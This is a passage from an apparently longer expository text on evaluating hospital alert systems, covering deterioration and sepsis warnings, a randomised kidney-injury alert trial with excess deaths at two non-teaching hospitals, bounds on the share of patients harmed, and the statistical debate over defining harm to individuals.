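One weakness of the analysis is that it uses each patient's highest score, which the alert can influence. Treatment may stop some patients' scores from rising much past 65, while the scores of those who don't respond climb out of the band. That would leave the patients who responded well just above the threshold, which could exaggerate the alert's benefit, though Gallo and colleagues expect any such effect to hide one. They found little delay between patients' first score of 65 or more and their highest score, which suggests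 the problem was small.

The estimate provides little information about the alert's effect on the very sickest patients. Of the 771 patients with recorded characteristics who reached 65, 421 had peak scores above 72 and had zero weight in the estimate. Staff may already have known that those patients were in danger, in which case the alert would add nothing. It might also have distracted staff from urgent treatment, and a comparison at 65 would not detect that.

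### When calling for help counts as a bad outcome

The Stanford result is hard to interpret because its outcome includes calls to the response team. A call may mean that a patient has collapsed, or that a nurse noticed trouble early. In New Jersey, the alert was meant to increase calls, and they rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays. That rise would look like harm under Stanford's outcome. An alert that made staff too confident in their own checklist could also reduce calls and transfers to intensive care for patients who needed both.

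Deaths are harder to misinterpret, but the Stanford study had too few patients to measure the effect on them precisely. It estimated 0.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, with an interval from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more.

When Gallo and colleagues added deaths in hospital to their list of bad outcomes, the estimated benefit shrank from 10.4 points to 7.0 and was no longer statistically significant. The longer list adds only patients who died without any escalation, so the two estimates imply that such deaths rose by about 3.4 points. That could easily be chance, because both estimates are imprecise and they used slightly different bands of scores. Some of these patients may also have chosen comfort care, since the researchers could not identify and remove everyone who had. But an alert that discouraged necessary calls would produce the same pattern, and the records of those deaths could help show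 whether this happened.

### The alert and what came with it

Hospitals rarely introduce an alert alone. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a protocol for a study of Epic's index, describes an intervention that combines a model, a way of delivering its predictions and a routine for acting on them. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, said in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the credit for the lower death rate belongs to "the partnership around the algorithm" and not to the software itself. The researchers credit staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts, and the hospitals also began reviewing deaths to learn from them.

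He may be right, because Epic's index is not an especially good predictor. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at Yale New Haven Health System's seven hospital campuses. Epic's index had an AUC of 0.808, while NEWS, a score a nurse can work out by hand, had 0.829. At a high-risk threshold, the median warning before a patient died or went to intensive care was one hour with Epic's index and eight hours with NEWS. If the New Jersey programme saved lives, a simpler score with the same response team might have saved as many.

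The Californian study can't separate the effects of the parts either. Each hospital received the alert, the training and a round-the-clock response nurse with no patients of her own, so comparing hospitals across the staggered start dates measures the effect of the whole package. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment that explained the lower mortality, and they accept that a broad change in hospital culture may have caused it. Studies of other programmes also give some reason for caution. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* found at best small and inconsistent reductions in unexpected deaths, and one randomised trial of alerts cited by Escobar and colleagues found no change in deaths.

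At Stanford, the same trained staff looked after patients on both sides of the alert threshold of 65, so training can't explain the jump unless it worked only through the alerts. But the patients below 65 were still on a ward that used alerts. If staff relax about anyone who hasn't triggered one, a patient at 64 gets worse care than before the software arrived, and this harm makes the alert look helpful.

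The right comparison group depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whether to adopt the whole programme can compare it with the care it gives now. Anyone asking whether the software itself harms patients needs a comparison group with the same staff and training but no alerts, because an extra nurse could save enough lives to conceal the deaths that bad alerts cause. A hospital could create that group by training every ward first, then switching on the alerts at different dates. It could also have the software generate alerts on some wards without sending them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients that withheld the alerts for one group in this way.

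### Which design would expose harm

A staggered rollout with recalculated scores is the best of these designs for finding harm. It includes the sickest patients, lets evaluators check those who never trigger an alert, and makes it less likely that falling mortality elsewhere will hide a rise. It can also be precise, since the Californian interval for deaths was far narrower than Stanford's. Randomizing the launch order would make it stronger, and evaluators should report results separately for patients with scores far above the threshold. Regression discontinuity is a useful second test because it doesn't rely on hospitals sharing a trend, but it would miss a small excess of deaths unless many thousands of patients had scores near the threshold. A before-and-after comparison could miss even serious harm.

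These methods depend on records that a hospital has to plan for before launch:

- Every score, with its time, the model version and the threshold, including scores that triggered nothing. The hospital also needs the underlying measurements from before launch, so that researchers can recalculate earlier patients' scores.
- Whether each alert reached anyone, and the reason if the software withheld it. Gallo and colleagues could not reliably separate silent test alerts from the rest.
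- The time of each comfort-care order, so that evaluators can apply the same exclusions to every group.
- When staff responded and what they did. Escobar and colleagues could not reconstruct this.
- Deaths up to a fixed day after the first crossing, wherever the patient died.
- The launch date on each ward, and the dates of training, staffing changes and other new programmes, such as the sepsis alert in New Jersey.

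## Kidney-injury alerts: what a randomised trial shows about harm, on average and in one patient

Evaluators of deterioration alerts had to search for comparison patients who resembled those whose staff received a warning. A trial that randomises which patients' doctors see an alert creates this comparison group, so the death rate among patients without alerts estimates the baseline risk of patients with alerts.

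*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of this kind. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it. The alert used a fixed rule, not AI. It appeared if a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest value of the previous week. But like many AI systems, it interrupted busy doctors with warnings about very sick people, and an AI alert could do harm in the same way.

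### No effect on average

Between March 2018 and December 2019, the records system at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island enrolled 6,030 adults as they met the rule. For 3,059 of them, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of tests. For the other 2,971, the system logged the alert without showing it. Just under a third of each group were in intensive care.

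The primary outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). In each group, 8.9% died.

Doctors responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% and 63%, respectively. Doctors often treated patients in both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients without them, making the effect look smaller. Wilson and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a difference between the groups that shrank over time, and found none.

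### More deaths at two hospitals

The equal death rates concealed a large difference between hospitals. Four of the six were teaching hospitals, where doctors train, and two were not:

| | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
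| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | |

The alert group had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals than it would have had at the usual-care rate, and roughly that many fewer at the teaching hospitals. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but its analyses combined all the hospitals, so these differences would have cancelled out.

Researchers who divide patients in enough ways will eventually find a group that did badly by chance. In this trial, the researchers planned part of the analysis in advance. In May 2018, about five weeks after enrolment began, they added a test of whether the alert's effect differed between hospitals. Neither of the non-teaching hospitals had started using alerts yet, and Wilson and colleagues say no data influenced the decision. The test gave a borderline P value of 0.05 for both the primary outcome and death.

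Grouping the hospitals by teaching status came later, after the researchers had seen the results. To test whether the alert's effect really differs between two groups, it isn't enough that the result is significant in one and not in the other. The test has to compare the two effects directly:

ratio of relative risks = 1.82 / 0.89 = 2.04

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.2, and Wilson and colleagues report a P value of 0.001. This P value overstates the evidence, because six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways and this split was chosen after the fact. Multiplying the P value by 31, a crude and rather harsh correction, gives 0.03.

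Chance differences between the randomised groups explain part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for how sick patients were at the start, the relative risk at the non-teaching hospitals dropped from 1.82 to 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31). In the group without alerts, 8.6% of patients died within 14 days, the same as among patients with kidney injury at these hospitals in the two years before the trial, so an unusually healthy comparison group doesn't seem to explain the gap.

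The count also leaves out deaths after discharge. *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), a note with the trial's public data, says the researchers assumed that patients who went home alive before day 14 had no later event. It calls this assumption relatively safe, with dialysis as the example, but the assumption is less safe for death. If alerts kept dying patients in hospital longer, the alert group would appear to have more deaths. But across the whole trial, patients in both groups stayed about equally long and were about equally likely to leave for hospice care.

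Nobody knows how the alerts could have caused deaths. Accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths, though extra fluid was the most obvious possible cause because it can overload the heart and lungs. Accounting for drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts did not explain them either. With only 92 deaths at these two hospitals, such an analysis could easily miss a real cause. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may distract doctors from more important problems or push them into unnecessary treatment, and that teaching hospitals may have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes. They call the finding "hypothesis generating", which seems right. It is strong enough to justify checking every hospital separately when an alert is introduced, but not to conclude that alerts are dangerous at all non-teaching hospitals.

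### What other studies of kidney alerts found

No later study has settled the question. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China, in which doctors received alerts and general treatment advice on their phones. Care changed much more than at the American hospitals. Doctors gave new intravenous fluids to 82.6% of patients with alerts and 61.8% of those without, and halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Yet 19.9% of patients with alerts died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of the others, a difference of 2.2 points (interval −1.1 to 5.4). The trial is less reliable than its design suggests, because the researchers analysed only 2,208 of the 4,536 patients they had randomised. Most of the others turned out not to qualify, and exclusions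 after randomisation can leave the groups unequal.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, six of them randomised. In the 12 that reported deaths, the relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.03). Chen and colleagues did not compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals, so their average could hide the same pattern. They also found that alerts raised the use of dialysis from about 59 to 68 patients per 1,000, but rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. As with calls to a rapid response team, more dialysis could mean that patients' kidneys got worse or that doctors acted sooner.

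Studies without randomisation have been more favourable. Li and colleagues counted ten, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The difference shows up in death rates:

| Study | Comparison | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian hospital, 3,174 patients | Before and after | 36.7% | 30.5% |
| Study cited by Wilson and colleagues, 64,512 patients | Before and after | 10.2% | 9.4% |
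| Wilson and colleagues, 6,030 patients | Randomised | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Li and colleagues, 2,208 patients (28 days) | Randomised | 34.0% | 35.6% |

The Brazilian figures come from *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* (Tome, Ramalho and colleagues, 2022). The hospital ran the software silently for the first half of 2018 and switched the alerts on in July. The later patients were somewhat healthier, since 2.9% of them had weakened immune systems, down from 5.6%, and fewer had digestive diseases, a category that included cirrhosis. These differences are too small to explain a fall in mortality of six percentage points, and the alert was still linked to fewer deaths after adjustment. But the hospital had also trained its staff and had a pharmacist review the prescriptions of every patient with kidney injury. By stopping harmful drugs, the pharmacist may have prevented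 deaths that the alert alone would not have.

In the larger before-and-after study, deaths among patients without kidney injury did not change over the same period. This makes a general improvement in the hospitals' care a less likely explanation for its results, though kidney care could have improved for other reasons. Wilson and colleagues also cite a British trial that introduced alerts in stages and covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients went home sooner, but deaths did not change. The randomised evidence suggests that a kidney alert on its own saves few lives, if any. Adding training and drug review might save more, but before-and-after studies can't show how much of the improvement they found came from those additions.

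### Randomised trials of machine-learning alerts

Trials of alerts based on machine learning are rarer, but one found fewer deaths among patients in the alert group. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of death and warns the doctor if the risk is high. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

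*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, MADLAD, of a model that helps Swedish dispatchers choose between patients when there aren't enough ambulances. The model uses the caller's answers and the nurse's notes to estimate who is sicker. A computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw the model's choice. A decision counted as right if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs, as measured by the NEWS score. Dispatchers made the right decision in 68.3% of 1,245 situations with the model's help and in 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, interval 1.00 to 1.63).

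That improvement is modest and only just statistically significant. The researchers planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that one of them could include the study in a doctoral thesis. The outcome was the quality of the decision, so the study doesn't show whether anyone lived longer.

The ambulance trial also shows why an average can leave people uneasy. Whenever the model changes a dispatcher's mind, one patient gets an ambulance sooner and another waits longer. Even if the model saves lives overall, a patient who would otherwise have had the first ambulance may die. Kidney alerts may also save some patients and kill others, though the trade-off is less obvious.

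### From two death rates to one patient

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with alerts and 8.6% without. Suppose for now that these are the true death rates and that the alert caused the difference. Every patient then belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would die with an alert and whether they would die without one. The trial doesn't reveal anyone's type, but it does restrict how common each type can be:

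die either way + die only with an alert = 15.6%

die either way + die only without an alert = 8.6%

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the share of patients killed by alerts must be 7.0 percentage points higher than the share saved. Many combinations satisfy this, and the two extremes are:

| Type of patient | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 8.6% | 0% |
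| Dies only with an alert (harmed) | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Dies only without an alert (saved) | 0% | 8.6% |
| Survives either way | 84.4% | 75.8% |

In the first extreme, alerts prevented no deaths and caused every extra death in the alert group. In the second, no patient would have died both with and without an alert, so alerts caused every death in the alert group and would have prevented every death in the other group. The second extreme is hard to believe, since some patients must have been too ill for a pop-up to matter, but the trial's death rates don't rule it out. The share of patients harmed by alerts therefore lies between 7.0%, in the first extreme, and 15.6%, in the second.

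The same figures give a range for the probability of causation, the chance that a patient who died with an alert would have lived without it:

lowest: 7.0 / 15.6 = 45%

highest: 15.6 / 15.6 = 100%

The alert caused between about 27 and all 59 of the deaths in the alert group. That is about 46% to 100% of them, a range that extends to both sides of 50%, the usual threshold in civil courts.

If we assume that alerts never save anyone, both answers equal their lower bounds, 7.0% and 45%. Epidemiologists often make this assumption, called monotonicity, about exposures such as poisons. It is much harder to justify for a warning designed to save lives. If the alerts really did lower the death rate at the four teaching hospitals, the assumption is false there, and it would be odd if alerts could save patients at those hospitals but none at the other two.

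These ranges treat the trial's estimates as exact, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from about 2.4 to 11.6 percentage points, so the minimum share harmed could be well below 7.0%. If the true relative risk were 1.22, the bottom of its interval, the lowest possible probability of causation would be 18%. With the adjusted relative risk of 1.58, it would be 37%. These figures don't account for the possibility that the subgroup finding arose by chance.

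The trial's overall death rates are almost no help in working out what alerts did to individual patients. With 8.9% dying in each group, alerts may have harmed nobody or as many as 8.9% of patients, and the probability of causation could be anything from 0% to 100%. Lin and colleagues' result has the same limitation, since deaths could have fallen from 4.3% to 3.6% even if alerts killed some patients, as long as they saved more.

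Information about patients can narrow the range. Because alerts harmed at least 7.0% of patients at the non-teaching hospitals, and 12.7% of the trial's patients were there, they must have harmed at least 0.9% of patients overall:

0.127 × 7.0% = 0.9%

Separating the hospitals raised the minimum above zero. Dividing the patients further, for example by age or kidney function, could raise it again, but each group would be smaller and its death rates less certain. An exact answer would require information that predicts with certainty what happens to each patient under at least one of the two options. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call that "a most unusual state of affairs".

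### Whether decisions should depend on who would have lived

No trial can count the deaths an alert caused, so statisticians disagree about whether anyone should try to use that number in a decision. The dispute matters for AI because designers have to tell a system what to aim for, and "do no harm" could mean avoiding harm on average or avoiding harm to each individual patient.

One side compares each patient's two possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off the patient would have been under the default, counting only patients who would have been better off. When the only outcomes are survival and death, the average harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived under the default. Benefit is the reverse, and the two are linked:

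benefit − harm = survival rate with the action − survival rate with the default

Richens and colleagues compare two treatments. Out of 100 patients, the first saves 30 and kills none, while the second saves 40 and kills ten. Both have a net gain of 30 survivors, so a system that maximises survival scores them equally, but Richens and colleagues believe doctors would prefer the first. They therefore subtract a penalty from the system's objective, equal to the harm multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly the system avoids harm. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

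Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl make a similar proposal for choosing treatments. According to *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), they take "first, do no harm" to mean that the probability of harm deserves more weight than the probability of benefit. Mueller and Pearl estimate these probabilities by combining data from a trial with records of what happens when patients choose for themselves.

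In one of their invented examples, 49% of treated men in a trial recover, as do 21% of untreated men. Outside the trial, 49% of all men choose the treatment and recover, 21% decline it and recover, and the other 30% don't recover. The trial implies that 49% of men would recover if all were treated, and the men who choose treatment already account for that 49%. So none of the men who decline would recover if treated. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose treatment would recover without it. The treatment therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%. Women have the same results in the trial, but their choices and recoveries outside it imply that the treatment helps 28% of them and harms none.

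Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but call the approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor requires the share helped to be at least three times the share harmed, the treatment fails for men, because 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63. If the doctor then treats no men, 21% recover instead of 49%, which Dawid and Senn find hard to regard as ethical. A better use of the same information is to ask each man whether he wants the treatment. If only those who want it get it, 70% recover, which is the best result however one weighs harm against benefit.

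They also doubt that the records and the trial would ever match closely enough for the calculation. In the TARGET arthritis trial, two parts with nearly identical protocols enrolled noticeably different patients, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients taking the same drug. People who join a trial probably differ even more from people who don't.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that medicine already uses a different meaning of harm. A doctor gives proper care by prescribing a treatment that trials have found as good as the alternative, even though some patients may have done better on the alternative. On their "interventionist" definition, a treatment does harm if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. If the subgroup finding is real, alerts were harmful by this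 definition at the non-teaching hospitals, and we can conclude this without knowing which of the 59 patients would have lived.

When a death caused and a death prevented count equally, both definitions lead to the same decision, because benefit minus harm is the difference in survival. If they are weighted differently, the decision also depends on how many patients the alerts kill, which cannot be known. If the teaching hospitals' death rates are taken at face value, alerts save one more patient per 100 than they kill. A hospital that gives a death caused twice the weight of a death prevented should then keep the alerts only if they kill fewer than one patient in 100, but the trial's results are compatible with any number from 0 to 7.9 per 100.

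The weights also depend on which option counts as doing something. If a hospital has used alerts for ten years, switching them off is the new action, and it harms the patients who die as a result. The extra weight on harm would then favour keeping the alerts, even though it would have discouraged the hospital from introducing them.

Mueller and Pearl "strongly object" to the idea that a rational person could leave counterfactuals out entirely. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether there is harm, and that people on both sides will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". In December 2025, Sawant and Stensrud added the tuberculosis example described earlier, in which counting who does worse ranks three treatments in a circle. Using average scores avoids the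 circle, but someone still has to judge how to score the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud give one plausible scale that puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that exactly reverses the order.

Dawid and Senn have the better case on whether a hospital should use an alert. Average outcomes can be measured, and a rule that accepts more deaths overall in order to cause fewer of them needs a stronger defence than its supporters have given. But a bereaved family wants to know whether the alert caused one particular death, which can't be determined from average outcomes. The probability of causation, which Dawid has also worked on, addresses that question.

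### Harm along separate pathways and in simulated patients

Two papers from 2026 extend the counting of harmed patients. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does through an intermediate step from the harm it does in other ways. For example, a kidney alert might kill one patient by leading the doctor to give too much fluid and another by distracting the doctor.

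Separating the pathways can reveal harm that cancels out within the same person. Suppose the interruption would kill half of patients by distracting the doctor, but the extra fluid rescues them. The other half would have died without an alert. The interruption would have saved them by making the doctor look again, but the extra fluid kills them. Everyone ends up as they would have without the alert, so the total harm is zero, yet each pathway harms half of the patients. A hospital that learned this could keep the interruption and drop the fluid advice for the second group.

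These shares are even harder to measure than total harm. Yan and colleagues apply their method to an American experiment that offered families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. They estimate that the offer worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty, although adults' mental health improved on average. The experiment assigned vouchers at random but not the neighbourhoods where families ended up, so the estimate assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both where people lived and their mental health. The estimate also counts even slight worsening as harm.

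*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) examines software that simulates patients, which researchers use to try out treatments before a clinical trial. A simulator can produce the same imaginary patient's outcomes with and without treatment, so researchers can count how many simulated patients the treatment harms, which they can't do with real patients in a trial. However, two simulators can give different counts even when they predict the same value for every risk.

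In their example, either of two treatments leaves a patient in one of three states of health, all equally likely, and half of the patients in each state do badly. In one simulator, each patient would do badly in every state or in none, so the choice of treatment makes no difference to anyone's outcome and the harm is zero. In the other, each patient would do badly in one or two of the three states, and the two treatments always lead to different states. A third of patients then do badly on the first treatment but would have done well on the second. Data on real patients would fit both simulators equally well, because each real patient gets only one treatment.

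One third is the maximum only if the chance events that determine a patient's state are independent of those that determine what happens next, and if the first treatment has lasting effects only through that state. Relaxing these assumptions far enough raises the maximum to one half, the limit set by the death rates alone. Qi and Xiong also tested two public simulators, one of them for sepsis, and found that their more elaborate analysis did not narrow the range of possible harm any more than a simpler one did. A developer who reports that an AI system harmed 2% of simulated patients is therefore reporting an assumption built into the simulator, unless separate evidence supports how the simulator links each patient's two outcomes.

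## Monitoring sepsis warnings: when prevented deaths look like false alarms

Most hospital alerts never go through a randomised trial like the one for kidney alerts. Evaluators often compare patients whose clinicians acted on an alert with those whose clinicians did not, and later check whether the alerts are still accurate. Evidence on sepsis alerts shows that clinicians' decisions can distort both results.

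### Fewer deaths after a prompt response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, checks hospital records for early signs of sepsis. When it finds them, it marks the patient with an icon, and a clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area introduced it one after another, starting in April 2018.

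Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received any antibiotics. They compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with the rest, adjusting for recorded symptoms and severity. The risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%).

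Every patient in both groups had an alert, so the study estimates the value of confirming it promptly, not of having TREWS. Nobody randomised the confirmations. Clinicians at these hospitals were more likely to dismiss a septic patient's alert if the patient lacked the usual symptoms, was very ill overall, or triggered the alert in the evening or at night. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* adds that a late response may mean the care team was small or overwhelmed. Any of these could raise a patient's risk of death regardless of what the clinician did with the alert.

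Suppose that 1,000 patients have typical sepsis and 1,000 have a confusing form that is twice as deadly, and that confirming an alert helps nobody:

| | Risk of death | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Not confirmed in time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sepsis | 12% | 700 | 84 | 300 | 36 |
| Confusing sepsis | 24% | 400 | 96 | 600 | 144 |
| All | | 1,100 | 180 (16.4%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |

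The death rate is 18% lower among patients whose sepsis is confirmed promptly, simply because clinicians recognise typical sepsis more easily. Adjustment removes this difference only if the records show which patients were hard to diagnose.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for many factors, so a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole result. The TREWS result is more robust than the vasopressin study's, with an E-value of 1.76 compared with 1.46, though the effect of an exhausted night team treating a baffling patient might be nearly that strong.

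The definition of sepsis may add another distortion. Researchers identified septic patients afterwards, partly from clinicians' orders for suspected infection. A mildly ill patient whose clinician confirmed the alert would probably have had such orders and counted as septic. A similar patient whose clinician dismissed it might not have counted, so the promptly confirmed group would include more mild cases.

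Later accounts often omit these doubts. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which uses the commercial version, wrote that the system's accuracy and high adoption "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality". Bayesian Health, which sells the system, said patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts in time, according to Healthcare Dive. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, even calls the study a "trial". The US FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records an April 2026 finding that Bayesian's device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That finding doesn't require proof that the device saves lives.

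### Why a successful alert seems to decay

Once an alert is in use, the hospital has to check that it stays accurate, since changes in patients, record-keeping or treatment can make an old model unreliable. The obvious check is how often the predicted event follows an alert, a share called the positive predictive value. Here are 100 invented alerts for septic shock, with the same patients and the same model in both columns:

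| | Alerts hidden from clinicians | Alerts shown to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patient goes into shock | 40 | 20 |
| Treatment prompted by the alert prevents shock | 0 | 20 |
| Patient would not have gone into shock anyway | 60 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model now seems half as accurate as before. If a hospital switched it off for that reason, 20 more patients would go into shock for every 100 alerts it would have given.

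Treatment that makes a prediction look wrong by preventing the predicted event is called a confounding medical intervention. It is the reverse of the self-fulfilling prophecy in the radiotherapy example, where acting on the model made its predictions look better. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. The model stayed the same, but its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more common and more effective. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who had the bad outcome tended to have lower scores than those who didn't.

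Clinicians' actions can also make a model look better than it is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance came from data that existed because a clinician was already worried. Evaluators should therefore record when clinicians first suspected sepsis as well as what happened to the patient.

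### Estimating what would have happened without the model

Ansari and colleagues try to estimate the model's accuracy by comparing its alerts with the outcomes patients would have had without the alerts. Suppose the 100 alerts came from a hospital with 1,000 patients, and 20 of the 900 patients without an alert also went into shock. In total, 40 patients went into shock with the alerts on, and 60 would have without them.

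The model's causal effect, CE(M), is the difference between those two rates:

CE(M) = 40/1,000 − 60/1,000 = −0.02

If the hospital knew this number, it could correct the positive predictive value:

observed value − CE(M) / share of patients with an alert = 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 40%

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who had an alert. It appears to be 20 / 40 = 50%, but the corrected figure is:

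1 − (missed events as a share of all patients) / (observed event rate − CE(M)) = 1 − 0.02 / 0.06 = 67%

Specificity is the share of patients without the event who had no alert. It appears to be 880 / 960 = 91.7%, and the correction replaces the 960 with the 940 who would have avoided shock without the model:

0.88 / (1 − 0.04 − 0.02) = 93.6%

The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who avoid the event, needs no correction. Ansari and colleagues assume that the model changes care only by sending alerts, so patients without an alert get the same care as before. The value is therefore 880 / 900 = 97.8% with or without the model.

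The hard part is finding CE(M), since nobody observes the 60. The hospital could use the shock rate from before the launch, but that would assume nothing else had changed. Ansari and colleagues instead work from the treatment. A patient who would be treated with or without the model gains nothing from it, and neither does one who would go untreated either way. The model matters only where it changes who gets treated, so its effect is the total effect of treatment after the launch minus the total effect before:

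CE(M) = (effect among patients treated after × share treated after) − (effect among patients treated before × share treated before)

If clinicians treated 4% of patients before the launch and 12% afterwards, and treatment lowered the risk of shock by 25 percentage points among those who received it in both periods:

CE(M) = (−0.25 × 0.12) − (−0.25 × 0.04) = −0.02

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. A 65% error would make a true positive predictive value of 40% look like 14%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values, but became erratic at high thresholds that produced few alerts.

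### What the correction assumes

A simulation can confirm the algebra, but a hospital also has to know how well the treatment works. Estimating that from records is subject to the same confounding by indication that affected the AI Clinician.

If hidden severity biases the treatment effect equally before and after the launch, the resulting error in the positive predictive value is easy to calculate:

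size of error = error in the treatment effect × extra patients treated / alerts

Suppose the evaluator thinks treatment lowers the risk by 15 percentage points when it really lowers it by 25. With 100 alerts and 80 extra patients treated, the corrected positive predictive value is 8 points too low, at 32% instead of 40%.

Overestimating the treatment's benefit is more dangerous. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the model has decayed, so that only 20 of its 100 alerts go to patients who were heading for shock. An evaluator who believes in the 25-point benefit will still add 20 points, counting 20 false alarms as prevented cases of shock, and report a healthy 40%.

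Ansari and colleagues point out that the error should nearly vanish when treatment is scarce. If intensive care is always full, alerts can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do. But this holds only if the bias stays the same, and changing who gets the beds could easily change how treated patients differ from untreated patients.

The assumption about patients without alerts is also doubtful, because staff may be less watchful when no alert appears. If that caused shock in 9 more of the 900, the negative predictive value would fall from 97.8% to 96.8%, and the hospital would record the 9 as cases the system missed, although the system had caused them. Ansari and colleagues report that the corrected figures stayed close to the truth in the two of their four simulated scenarios where clinicians treated patients less readily without an alert. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show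 how well the method would work on a busy ward.

The method handles only one yes-or-no outcome and one prediction per patient, while many hospital alerts rescore patients throughout their stay. It also assumes that clinicians see only the alert, but some systems display the score itself. If a new blood test or guideline starts prompting the same treatment, Ansari and colleagues use the event rate from before the launch instead of the current rate among patients without alerts. This requires the rate to have stayed the same.

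### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can avoid estimating the treatment effect by hiding a few alerts at random and tracking those patients. They receive usual care, so their outcomes show directly how often the model is right. By hiding 100 alerts a year, the hospital would measure a positive predictive value of 40% to within about 10 percentage points.

Comparing hidden with visible alerts also measures whether the system helps or harms patients, which none of the other monitoring methods does. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for how many patients it takes to detect that predictions affect outcomes. If the event rates in the two groups are p and q:

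patients per group = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

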